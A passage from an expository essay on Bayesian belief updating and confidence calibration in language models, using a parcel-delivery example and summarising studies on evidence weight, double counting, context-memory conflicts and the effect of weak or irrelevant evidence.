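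The martingale property still holds because it concerns a different average, taken over both the case where H is true and the case where it is false. The agent has to include both because it doesn't know which it is in. The courier's log raises the average credence in arrival from 0.50 to 0.82 for parcels that arrived on Monday and lowers it to 0.18 for those that didn't. If the agent can't tell which kind of parcel it has, its expected credence therefore stays at 0.50.

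*Decentralized Bayesian learning in dynamic games* works out the same rise for a clue that is wrong equally often in both directions. In that 2016 paper's formula, p is the credence in the truth and s is the chance that the clue is wrong:

rise = p(1 − p)²(1 − 2s)² / ([ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)] × [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s])

For the log, where p is 0.5 and s is 0.1, the rise is 0.32. The rise is zero only if the clue is worthless (s is 0.5) or the credence p is already 0 or 1.

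Here is what happens to the 100 parcels that arrived, when the reader checks the log and then learns who wrote the entry:

| Parcels that arrived | Before | After the log | After learning who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with a courier's entry | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10 with an entry by software | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 with no entry | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

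The reader's average credence in the truth rises at both steps. But in one case out of ten, a misleading log lowers credence in the truth to 0.10, and in another one out of ten, credence in the truth rises to 0.90 and then reverses. The reader makes no mistake in any of these cases.

The gain can also be too small to notice. Francetich and Kreps begin with Alice, who gives a die a 0.9 chance of being fair and a 0.1 chance of having a slight bias towards five. If the die is fair, her credence that it is fair will average 0.90007 after one throw, but one time in six she will see a five and her credence will drop to 0.88.

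*Posterior Probabilities* (2022) extends the result from averages to whole distributions. For any level, an agent's credence in the true answer is at least as likely to exceed that level as the agent would have predicted without knowing the truth. For example, before opening the log, the reader expects a 50% chance that their credence in arrival will reach 0.90, but for parcels that did arrive, the chance is 90%.

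All this requires the agent to have the right likelihoods. If the reader believes that 90% of arrived parcels get an entry when only 40% do, the reader's average credence in arrival for the parcels that did arrive falls from 0.50 to 0.42. So if a model's confidence in correct answers declines steadily across many fairly drawn questions, that is a sign that it misjudges its evidence.

### Confidence in the current best answer

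Users see the model's confidence in whichever answer it currently prefers, and this too can't be expected to fall. By the martingale property, the credence in today's favourite will, on average, be the same tomorrow. If another answer is the favourite tomorrow, its credence will be at least as high as that of today's favourite by then. So the expected credence in tomorrow's favourite is at least the current credence in today's.

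However, the expected rise in confidence is zero unless the evidence might put another answer ahead. After reading a log entry, the reader gives "arrived" a probability of 0.90. Learning who wrote the entry might lower this to 0.50, which would only tie "arrived" with "did not arrive". A rise is four times as likely as a fall, but the fall would be four times as large, so the reader can't expect to become any surer.

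Because Kendall's tau counts only the direction of each change, it can favour the wrong reader. Suppose three readers go through all 200 parcels, starting at 0.50, and we record their confidence in their current answer:

| Reader | After the log | After learning who handled the parcel | InfoECE | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0.90 | 1.00, 0.90 or 0.50 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Ignores who handled it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 |
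| Grows surer after any message | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The reader who becomes more confident after any message gets the best tau and almost no calibration penalty. InfoECE also fails to detect the reader who ignores the software, because it averages over all parcels at the same stage, and that reader's underconfidence in the couriers' entries cancels out the overconfidence in the automatic ones.

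Zhang and colleagues chose data that suit their requirement. They point out that if two models played questioner and answerer, irrelevant or misleading early questions could leave confidence flat or lower it. They therefore had a model that knew the answer give a helpful hint at each turn, and kept only conversations that ended with a correct answer that the guesser judged to be the only one possible. If we kept only the 80 arrived parcels that end at 1.00, confidence would likewise rise at every step. A high tau is a reasonable goal for such data, but the same goal would penalise good reasoning in a conversation that might include a notice about the software.

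### Growth without calibration

A study of scientific evidence shows that average growth in a model's confidence can reveal little about the quality of its probabilities. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built about 96,000 test cases from published biology for *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Each case has a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain cancer cell line, and up to 16 results from related experiments. The result that settles the hypothesis is hidden, and half the hypotheses are true. For 256 cases in each of three fields, the researchers recorded each model's probability before any evidence and after each added result.

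All seven models assigned a higher average probability to the correct verdict (true or false) after 16 results than after none. The rise was statistically clear in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and field. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on experiments that disable genes to test whether cancer cells depend on them.

Qwen3-30B-A3B without extended thinking moved furthest towards the truth. The evidence multiplied its odds on the correct verdict by a geometric average of about 2.7, compared with 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. Yet it was the worst calibrated of the seven models. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes, was 0.334. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

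A model's average probability for the truth can rise while its Brier score gets worse. Suppose a model always moves from 0.5 to 0.99 for one of two verdicts and is right 70% of the time. Its average probability for the truth rises to about 0.70, but its Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.29 because it assigns 0.99 when it should assign 0.7.

Igoe and colleagues also compared the size of each update with how much the odds of the hypothesis being true had really changed. A score of 1 means the updates were the right size, and a lower score means the model overreacted. Qwen3 without thinking scored 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large, though random variation between its answers accounts for some of that. Every model scored below 1. The best score was 0.89, from a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained with a reward for low squared error, and its difference from 1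 could be due to chance.

The current commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had a different weakness. Their probabilities were generally too low, and neither model beat a constant 0.5 on the Brier score, even though both would rate a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. Igoe and colleagues fixed most of this with a simple rescaling fitted to cases with known outcomes. Much of the problem was therefore in the scale of the numbers rather than in how the models assessed the evidence.

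### Calibration in every evidence state

It is better to require that confidence be accurate for the evidence the model has, even when a new clue should lower it. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, call this evidence-state calibration. They want a model's confidence before it answers to equal its chance of answering correctly from the evidence it has, and to change by the same amount as that chance when the evidence changes.

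Ordinary calibration doesn't ensure the second part, since a model that outputs 0.5 for every parcel is calibrated overall. Li and colleagues prove that a model's squared error is exactly the sum of two errors, one in its average confidence for each question and one in how its confidence changes between states of the same question. Giving every state of a question the same confidence can remove only the first error.

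Their training method, SuffiCE, first pairs each question with different sets of evidence. For medical cases, the researchers combine the patient's history with various selections from the physical examination, imaging and other tests. For questions that take three steps, they supply none, some or all of the three paragraphs needed, and fill the gaps with related but unhelpful paragraphs so that the amount of text doesn't reveal how many of the needed paragraphs are present. The model answers ten times with each set of evidence, and the researchers then fine-tune a copy of it so that its probability of choosing "answer now" over "seek more information" matches the share of correct answers.

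Training lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% on all three datasets for four open-weight models, which ranged in size from 4 billion parameters to Kimi K2.6. One test case was a two-day-old boy with a blocked bowel, whose diagnosis depends on a biopsy. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Evidence | Share of answers correct | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
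| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The untrained confidence never falls as evidence is added, so it would score well on Kendall's tau, but it is close to 1 even when the model is usually wrong. The trained confidence falls slightly after the examination and is far more useful, although its value of 0.50 with the history alone is still too high.

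The three-step questions show the same contrast. One asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. Paragraphs identifying the religion and the convert seem to bring the model closer to the answer, but it can't name the arbitrator without the last paragraph. When given only the first two paragraphs for questions of this type, the untrained model had an average confidence of 0.71 and a success rate of 0.06. Training lowered its average confidence to 0.16.

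Li and colleagues also trained a model for just as long on complete evidence alone, and it did worse on every dataset, so the benefit seems to come from practice with incomplete evidence. The skill transferred only partly from exam-style cases to real hospital cases. A model trained on the exam cases became better at ranking hospital cases by how likely it was to get them right, but its Brier score on them was worse than before training, because training had fitted its confidence to its lower success rate on the exam cases.

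No model could meet the requirement exactly on every question. If a parcel arrived but the log has no entry, a sensible model answers "no" every time and is always wrong. Its success rate on that question is 0, although the right confidence in its answer is 0.90. Confidence can match success only on average over parcels with the same evidence. This explains some of the error that remained after training, when changes in confidence still differed from changes in success by 0.18 to 0.29 on average.

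The targets can fall as well as rise, so a notice that made a log worthless would correctly lower them. But Li and colleagues didn't build any states around a defeater, so their results don't show whether a trained model would respond to one.

### When extra material removes the support

In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) train a model to recognize when it has enough evidence to answer. They pair each question with four contexts: unrelated material, part of the evidence, just enough evidence, and enough evidence with redundant or harmless additions. The model should answer only from the last two and otherwise decline.

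The researchers score each context by the log probability of the start of the correct answer minus the log probability of declining to answer. They train the model on the right output as usual, but also penalise it if its score is too high before the evidence is complete, fails to jump when the evidence becomes complete, or drops too far when they add the redundant material. A further penalty discourages the model from declining ordinary questions that it can answer.

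Sato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,400 questions. They compared their method with training on answers alone and with an existing method that teaches a model to decline by outputting a special token.

| Training | Starts answering at the right point | Keeps answering after redundant additions | Unsupported answers to outside questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary training | 80.7% | 71.9% | 9.5% |
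| Special token for declining | 78.1% | 90.4% | 10.1% |
| Answers only | 0% | 65.8% | 77.8% |

Training on incomplete evidence clearly matters, since the model trained only on answers never waited for enough evidence. Boundary training's lead over the special-token method is small and comes from one training run on one small model. Boundary training was also much worse at keeping an answer when the added evidence was redundant. This is a fault because redundant evidence doesn't weaken the case for the answer.

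Sato and colleagues say that a model should keep its answer when given extra material "unless the extra material invalidates the support". But they discard any question for which the additions change the answer, so training includes no examples of this exception. The model could learn to ignore whatever comes after sufficient evidence. A fifth context would test for this by adding a correction to the complete evidence, for instance that one of the paragraphs is about a different person with the same name. The model should then go back to declining to answer.

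## How firmly a belief should resist new evidence

Two readers can have the same well-founded confidence in an answer and still be right to react differently to new evidence. How much each should adjust their confidence depends on how much evidence it is already based on.

### Two coins at 0.50

Suppose someone tosses one coin twice and gets one head, then tosses another coin 40 times and gets 20 heads. They started out considering every possible bias of each coin equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, their credence that the next toss will land heads should be (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.50 for both coins (2/4 and 21/42). If each coin then lands tails eight times in a row, the credence falls to 0.17 (2/12) for the first coin but only to 0.42 (21/50) for the second.

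In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. The second coin's 0.50 has more weight than the first coin's, so the tails should change it less.

This is consistent with Bayes's rule, in which the new odds depend only on the old odds and the likelihood ratio, because the likelihood ratio can itself depend on earlier evidence. For the claim that the next toss will land heads, eight tails have a likelihood ratio of 1/5 with the first coin and 21/29 with the second, because 40 tosses had already revealed much about the second coin's bias. When earlier evidence leaves the ratio unchanged, equal credences should fall by the same amount. If a door camera recorded no delivery, a credence of 0.50 that the parcel arrived should fall to 0.11, both for someone who has read nothing and for someone who has read the log entry and the notice that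 software wrote it.

Keynes held that relevant new evidence always adds weight, even when it lowers the probability. But new evidence can make a belief less resistant. If the person learns that software invented 38 of the 40 tosses, and that the two real ones were a head and a tail, their credence stays at 0.50, but eight more tails would now lower it to 0.17.

### Measuring weight in a language model

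Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this resistance in nine open-weight models. They showed each model a coin's past tosses, either listed one by one or summarised as counts of heads and tails. They then added new tosses, usually 16, and asked for a prediction. By varying the proportion of heads in both the old and the new tosses, they could estimate how strongly the prediction depended on each:

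weight = number of new tosses × (effect of old proportion / effect of new proportion)

For an ideal reader with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the old proportion has four times the effect of the new one, so the old tosses have a weight of 16 × 4 = 64. The table gives the weight measured for 64 old tosses in the five largest models with complete results. One question was how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and the other was the probability of heads on the next toss.

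| Model | Next 100: listed | Next 100: summarised | Next toss: listed | Next toss: summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 when listed and 9 to 151 when summarised. The model with 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than those with 8 billion. Errors of this size affect how far a prediction moves when the evidence reverses. If half the 64 old tosses were heads and 4 of 16 new ones are, an ideal reader's prediction of heads falls from 0.50 to 0.45. It would fall to 0.35 if the old tosses counted as 9, and to 0.48 if they counted as 151.

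The layout of the new evidence also affected the size of the update. Raising the share of heads among the 16 new tosses from 25% to 75% should raise the predicted probability of heads by 0.10. Qwen3.8-27B's token probability for heads rose by 0.09 when the new tosses continued the line of old tosses, but by 0.38, almost four times the correct amount, when they were on their own line.

Li and colleagues propose that the models hold an answer without keeping a tally of the evidence behind it, and recover the weight of that evidence by rereading the text. To test this, they altered models' internal activations to mimic the effect of having read a record with more heads or more tails. In two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed at least three-quarters of the implanted change, although the effect of a real record usually lasted better. A passage of the same length about a library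 left the implanted change in place. These results fit the proposal, since the models had no text to reread in support of the implanted belief. But Qwen3.8-27B kept its implanted belief about as well as a real one, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

Writing out the counts largely fixed the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were listed or summarized. Among commercial models, Li and colleagues found weights near 64 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a list. Coin tosses are an easy case because two numbers contain all the relevant evidence, which is rarely true of the documents an agent replaces with notes.

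### Several reports from one source

The number of documents is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is when the documents depend on one another. If a reader sees a delivery recorded in both the courier's and the porter's logs, then learns that the porter just copies the courier's log, their credence that the delivery happened should fall from 0.99 to 0.90. It should fall even though nobody has questioned the delivery or the courier's log.

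Double counting causes a larger error later. If the camera recorded no delivery, a reader who still counts both entries ends at 0.91, while one who counts the courier's entry once ends at 0.53. The difference in confidence has grown from 0.09 to 0.38. People also treat agreement between dependent sources as independent corroboration, a mistake that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls correlation neglect.

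Reports are often only partly dependent. Two journalists who interview the same witness share the witness's mistakes but also make separate ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the correct credences for such cases. In its setup, two sources each produce three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source should count, and what credence they should lead to from a starting point of 0.50.

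| Correlation between the reports' accuracy | Worth in independent reports | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

A common instruction to models is to count each source once. This is right only in the last row, where the reports are always either all correct or all wrong, and it discards evidence in the other rows. Shao and colleagues told four current models how the reports arose and compared their answers with and without this instruction. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases, and their answers became worse, with a typical error of about 0.21. Nearly all of that error came from the instruction, so both models had been almost exactly right without it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when the reports were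 independent and better when they were copies.

Models that aren't told where their documents come from have to infer it, and how the evidence is divided into records affects what they infer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models 160 words of evidence from a single source. Splitting the same words into four records instead of one raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging evidence from four sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

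Part of this effect came from the extra headings and identifiers that come with more records. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same number of slots and the same length, the effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. In another test, with invented product reviews, it reversed for some models. Mistral-7B, for example, gave slightly less credit to a marketing claim spread over four records than to the same claim in one.

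It is reasonable for a model to respond somewhat to how evidence is packaged, because separate records often come from separate sources. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the sources from the text alone if the same text could have arisen in different ways. In such cases, the fault may lie with the search system that split the document. This defence is weaker for exact copies, because the repetition is visible, yet giving six models four copies of one piece of evidence moved their choices by 9 to 52 points.

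### How much of the earlier view survives

A model may also discount its earlier view merely because something new has arrived. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied this with arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15. They first recorded the probability that a model gave to various answers. They then told it that a calculator or a user had suggested one of them, such as 137 when the right answer was 127, and measured the probabilities again. Their formula uses log-odds, the logarithms of odds, to compare the suggested answer with another:

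final log-odds = (1 + a) × original log-odds + effect of the suggestion

For a coherent reader, a is 0, so the original log-odds count in full. A positive a amplifies them and a negative a discounts them. The factor 1 + a plays the same role as the exponent on the old odds in Augenblick and Rabin's formula for updating errors, where an exponent below 1 means neglecting earlier evidence.

In nine open-weight models, 1 + a ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. For example, if the credence in the parcel's arrival is 0.90 and 1 + a is 0.4, the old odds of 9 shrink to 2.4 before the new evidence has any effect. The contrary evidence from the camera then lowers the credence to 0.23, compared with 0.53 without that shrinkage.

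Discounting can be an improvement if the first view was overconfident, but an overconfident model should report less extreme odds from the start instead of waiting for a suggestion to correct them. In all nine models, the earlier view also counted for less after a tool's report than after a user's statement. For Gemma-4-E4B, the factor was 0.60 with a user and 0.00 with a tool, so its earlier preference between the two answers had no effect once a tool had reported.

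The direct effect of a suggestion typically multiplied the odds by more than 1,000. That isn't necessarily too much. If a calculator is right 90% of the time and its errors fall evenly on 1,000 numbers, a report of 137 favours 137 over any other number by 9,000 to 1.

Kawada and Kellis also tried two messages in a row. A second message that agreed with the first had less effect than the first, which is appropriate if the sources are dependent, but independent sources should have had more effect than this. The models largely discounted an exact repeat, as they should. A repeated calculator result is easier to recognise as the same evidence than a passage that recurs among other documents, which may explain why copies had an effect in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

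The clearest failures involved suggestions that the models could tell were wrong. In logic puzzles where a solution must satisfy a list of conditions, 12 models adopted at least 93% of the faulty solutions suggested to them. Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty solution when asked to check it, but adopted every one when it was offered as a suggestion. Longer reasoning helped in at least one case. On science problems, Gemma-4-31B adopted 93% of wrong suggestions when it answered immediately, but 21% in the third of cases where it reasoned longest. These models had at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may use their own checks more reliably.

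### When the context contradicts what a model knows

What a model learned in training also counts as evidence for its answer, even though it isn't in the context. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) gave two models questions with lists of facts, and falsified some of the facts so that the list pointed to a wrong answer. They told the models in the prompt that neither the list nor the model's own knowledge was automatically authoritative. The table covers only questions that the models answered correctly without any list.

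| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 8.2% | 72.4% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0% | 19.9% | 68.2% |

Both models usually abandoned a correct answer. Qwen mostly adopted the false one, while Llama mostly declined to choose.

Whether this is a fault depends on how often such lists are right. Suppose a model's memory is right half the time, the context is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the context is right nine times out of ten. The best policy would be to follow the context, but a model that did so would get every question in the table wrong, because the table includes only cases where memory was right and the context was wrong. If contexts were right only a quarter of the time, memory would be right in three out of four such disagreements.

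Pham and Tran conclude that a model needs an estimate of how often its contexts are right, because any fixed rule for choosing between the context and the model's own answer will fail in some settings. How much the two disagree can't replace this estimate. AdaCAD, an existing method, pushes a model more strongly towards the context when the context changes its prediction more. When the context was false, it pushed Llama about equally strongly whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

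Pham and Tran's own system has the model write notes from its own knowledge before it answers. The system then attaches a calibrated confidence to each note and uses a stated estimate of how reliable the context is. On the questions in the table, accuracy rose to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama. As with the coin counts, older evidence had more influence once the model had written it down.

### Forecasts that seem to move too little

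While some studies find that models give way too easily, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) concluded that models' updates were often inconsistent or too cautious. In *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information*, they used 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item from Metaculus, a site where people forecast future events. They asked six small models for a forecast before and after each news item, and compared the change with the change in the site's combined forecast. At best, a model's forecast moved in the same direction as the combined forecast, or stayed unchanged when it did, 35% of the time.

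The comparison makes the models look more cautious than they may have been. The models gave their stated forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't show a change of two or three percentage points, while Yuan and colleagues counted even the smallest human change as movement. The human forecasts also covered the whole period since the question was posted, when people could read other news, so a model that saw one headline had less reason to change its forecast. Missing news can't be the whole explanation, though, because giving the models all the collected headlines didn't help, and agreement fell for the two larger reasoning models.

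Human forecasts are also an uncertain standard for how much a model should update. The forecasters that Augenblick and Rabin studied moved their forecasts about 20% too much, so a model that moves less than people do could be closer to the right amount. The stronger evidence against these models is that they often moved in the wrong direction. They did better when Yuan and colleagues asked only whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, with the best model matching the human direction 49% of the time. This suggests that part of the difficulty was turning a judgement about the news into a number.

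### What a tester needs to know

To judge whether a reversal is too large or too small, a tester needs to know how the earlier pieces of evidence depend on one another and how reliable the new evidence is. If the model is estimating a quantity such as a coin's bias from repeated observations, the tester also needs to know how many observations the model has seen.

The parcel shows how much these facts matter. Suppose the courier's and porter's logs both have an entry, and the camera then shows no delivery. The camera never records a delivery that didn't happen, and while it is on it misses one real delivery in eight. These are the credences that a coherent reader should reach:

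| Relation between the logs | Before the camera | Camera was on all day | Camera was off half the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Porter copied the courier | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

The last column assumes that a delivery was equally likely at any time of day. A fall to 0.53 is exactly right in one cell and far too large in the cell above it, though the model may have read the same two entries and the same camera report in both cases.

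The tester should therefore state these facts in the prompt. To test a model without them, the tester can ask it in separate conversations how likely the porter is to have copied the log and how often the camera is off. The answers show how large a reversal the model's assumptions support. If the reversal fits those assumptions but they are wrong, the model needs better information about its sources, and training it to hold its answers more firmly would not help.

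## Weak evidence, irrelevant text and user pushback

A model's confidence can also fall after the addition of text that seems to contain little or no evidence against its answer, such as a weak argument for the answer, an irrelevant passage, or a user's disagreement without reasons. Whether the fall is justified depends largely on how the text got into the context.

### Weak support that lowers a prediction

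In a study published in 2011, the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked people how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some first read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers of such cars a $250 tax credit. According to Brown University, where the psychologists worked, these people gave lower estimates than those who hadn't read about the credit. But others who saw only the sentence about the credit rated it as evidence that more people would buy such cars.

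The effect persisted when money was at stake. *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes an experiment on 98 people about a month before the 2010 US mid-term elections. Some read only that elections to the House of Representatives were coming up, while others also read that a Republican in a close race had won a newspaper's endorsement. They could take $10 for certain, or $30 if the Republicans won the House. The gamble pays more on average if the chance of a Republican win is above one in three. People who had read about the endorsement were less likely to gamble. People were also less likely to bet that milk would spoil if they had read that the fridge had lost power for 30 minutes.

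Fernbach and colleagues think that people who are told one cause consider only that cause, while people who are told none think of their own, which is probably more convincing. If this is right, the fall is a mistake, because a tax credit doesn't remove any of the other reasons for buying an electric car.

*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) offers a more charitable explanation. Someone who wants to persuade us will normally use the best evidence they have, so weak evidence suggests they have nothing stronger. If a prosecutor calls only one witness, whose evidence is circumstantial, the jury may reasonably become less sure of the defendant's guilt.

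They tested this with a game about five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. A participant had to judge whether the sticks' average length was above or below 5 inches. A contestant who could see all five revealed one, hoping the participant would answer "longer" (or, in other rounds, "shorter"). About two-thirds of the 723 participants had said beforehand that they would expect a contestant to show the most extreme stick. When they saw a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, they rated the contestant's claim at 34.7 on average, where 50 was neutral and 100 was certain. The other participants averaged 50.1.

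If every length is equally likely and the sticks are independent, a judge should give "longer" a credence of 0.47 before seeing any stick, because an average of exactly 5 inches counts as neither verdict. A 6-inch stick picked at random raises this to 0.54. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, a 6-inch stick lowers it to 0.03, since all five sticks must then be 6 inches or shorter, and even an 8-inch stick leaves it at about 0.46. The participants who expected the strongest evidence were much more cautious than these figures, which is sensible for anyone unsure how the contestant chooses.

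This is good evidence that weak support can backfire for a sound reason, but it doesn't show that participants in the earlier experiments reasoned this way. The pragmatic explanation fits the tax credit example fairly well, because a reader who expects to hear about the most important policy may infer from a $250 credit that the government is doing little. It fits the milk example less well, since nobody in that story is trying to persuade anyone. Barnett and colleagues also let people form their own expectations about the contestant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought. The researchers accept that several mechanisms may be involved.

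### Faint praise and selected evidence

A similar inference explains why faint praise can harm the person it describes. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, showed 95 students an application to study mathematics at university and asked how strongly they favoured accepting the applicant, James. Some students then read a reference that called James "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Their ratings fell when James's maths teacher had written it, but didn't reliably change when the writer was a tutor who met him once a term. The same remark raised ratings when the teacher had first praised James's mathematical ability.

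A referee can state that James is good at maths, state that he isn't, or leave the matter out. Leaving it out is bad news if:

P(left out | good at maths) < P(left out | not good at maths)

This is likely for a teacher who knows James's work and wants to help him, but less likely for a tutor who knows nothing about his maths.

The students' probabilities only partly support this explanation. Of the 62 students who read only the faint praise, all but four gave probabilities that satisfied the inequality, and those four students' ratings didn't fall. But most students who read the tutor's reference must also have given probabilities that satisfied it, and their ratings didn't reliably fall. Across students, the ratings that Bayes's rule predicted correlated at 0.43 with the actual ones, so much of the variation remained unexplained.

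The parcel example shows how the same fact can count for or against a conclusion depending on who reports it. Suppose the courier firm has a signature for 80 of the 100 parcels that arrived on Monday and for 5 of the 100 that didn't arrive, because people sometimes sign for the wrong parcel. The firm's van was in the right street for 90% of the parcels that arrived and 60% of those that didn't, whether or not there was a signature. When a customer complains that a parcel is missing, the firm tries to show that it arrived. It cites the signature if it has one, the van's location if that is its only evidence, and nothing if it has neither.

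| The firm's reply | Arrived | Did not arrive | Credence in arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a signature | 80 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Cites only the van | 18 | 57 | 0.24 |
| Cites nothing | 2 | 38 | 0.05 |

A customer who looked up the van's location independently should raise their credence from 0.50 to 0.60, because the van's presence has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5. If the firm cites only the van, the customer's credence should fall to 0.24. Mentioning the van still helps the firm, because silence would have lowered the credence to 0.05. If the firm first produces a signature and then mentions the van, the credence rises from 0.94 to 0.96, just as praise for punctuality helped James once the teacher had praised his maths.

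The general principle is to condition on the fact that someone presented the evidence, as well as on its content. The likelihood ratio then has two factors:

P(E | H) / P(E | not H) × P(shown | E and H) / P(shown | E and not H)

The first factor is the ordinary strength of the evidence, which is 1.5 for the van. The second reflects how the source selects which evidence to cite. When the van was in the street, the firm cites only the van for 20% of the parcels that arrived and 95% of those that didn't, a ratio of 0.21. Multiplying the two factors gives about 0.32, which lowers the odds from 1 to 0.32 and the credence from 0.5 to 0.24.

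To check whether a model's fall in confidence has this justification, a tester can keep the sentence about the van and change its source. One version attributes it to the firm's complaints department, which can see every record, another to a neighbour who knows only where the van was, and a third to a program that picks one record at random. Confidence should fall in the first version and rise slightly in the other two. If it falls in all three, the model is mishandling weak support. If it rises in all three, the model is ignoring why the firm chose the sentence.

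Language models may show the weak evidence effect. When Kim and colleagues gave models explanations that rested on a guess or a vague memory, the models' stated confidence on two sets of quiz questions fell by one or two percentage points, while their accuracy rose by 5 to 18 points. The fall in confidence was not statistically significant, and the prompts didn't vary the source, so the result can't show whether the models were making a pragmatic inference.

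### Irrelevant text as a test without an excuse

Text that a tester picks at random from another subject is equally likely to appear whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the model's confidence in its answer should not change. A change in confidence after irrelevant text is the clearest flaw of the three, because the tester can identify it without knowing the right answer, how reliable the source is, or how the earlier pieces of evidence depend on one another.

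Both the content of the text and the choice to include it have to be irrelevant to the question. If a firm is asked about a missing parcel and describes the colour of its van, the evasion is a clue. The tester can remove this clue by telling the model that a program inserted the passage at random.

Kim and colleagues replaced each question's supporting passage with one from another question in the same dataset. On science questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence fell from 0.851 with no passage to 0.714 with an irrelevant one, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. GPT-4o's stated confidence fell from 0.925 to 0.861, and its accuracy from 73% to 70%. The one exception to the fall in stated confidence was GPT-3.5 on mathematics problems, where it rose slightly. Token probabilities also tended to fall, but agreement among samples did not fall significantly.

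GPT-3.5's loss of confidence was partly justified. On both sets of quiz questions, its average confidence fell by about 14 points and its accuracy by 14 or 15. A model that is easily distracted should be less confident when distractions are present, and the drop in confidence roughly matched the drop in accuracy. The underlying fault was that the passage made its answers less accurate at all. Less of GPT-4o's drop in confidence was justified, because its confidence fell by more than its accuracy.

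When Kim and colleagues put solutions to maths problems next to the quiz questions, the readings changed less than they did with passages from the same dataset. A passage on an unrelated science topic is easier to mistake for a clue than a maths solution is, especially if the prompt presents it as evidence. A tester who wants a control that no reader could reasonably take as evidence should therefore use text from a distant subject.

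### Irrelevant text that raises confidence

Text on an unrelated subject can still affect a model, and it doesn't always lower the model's confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested reasoning models on hard problems presented alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated problem in the same conversation, or alongside a second problem. The models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens when the context included other material. When Shakespeare preceded olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning shrank from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The other four models lost between 2.5 and 9.8 points of accuracy in the same condition.

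Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written about easier maths problems, cut off the last 64 tokens, and asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution. The model gave the highest confidence score to 62.0% of these solutions when it saw them alone, and to 90.4% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. Since the reasoning was the same, the extra text must have caused the rise.

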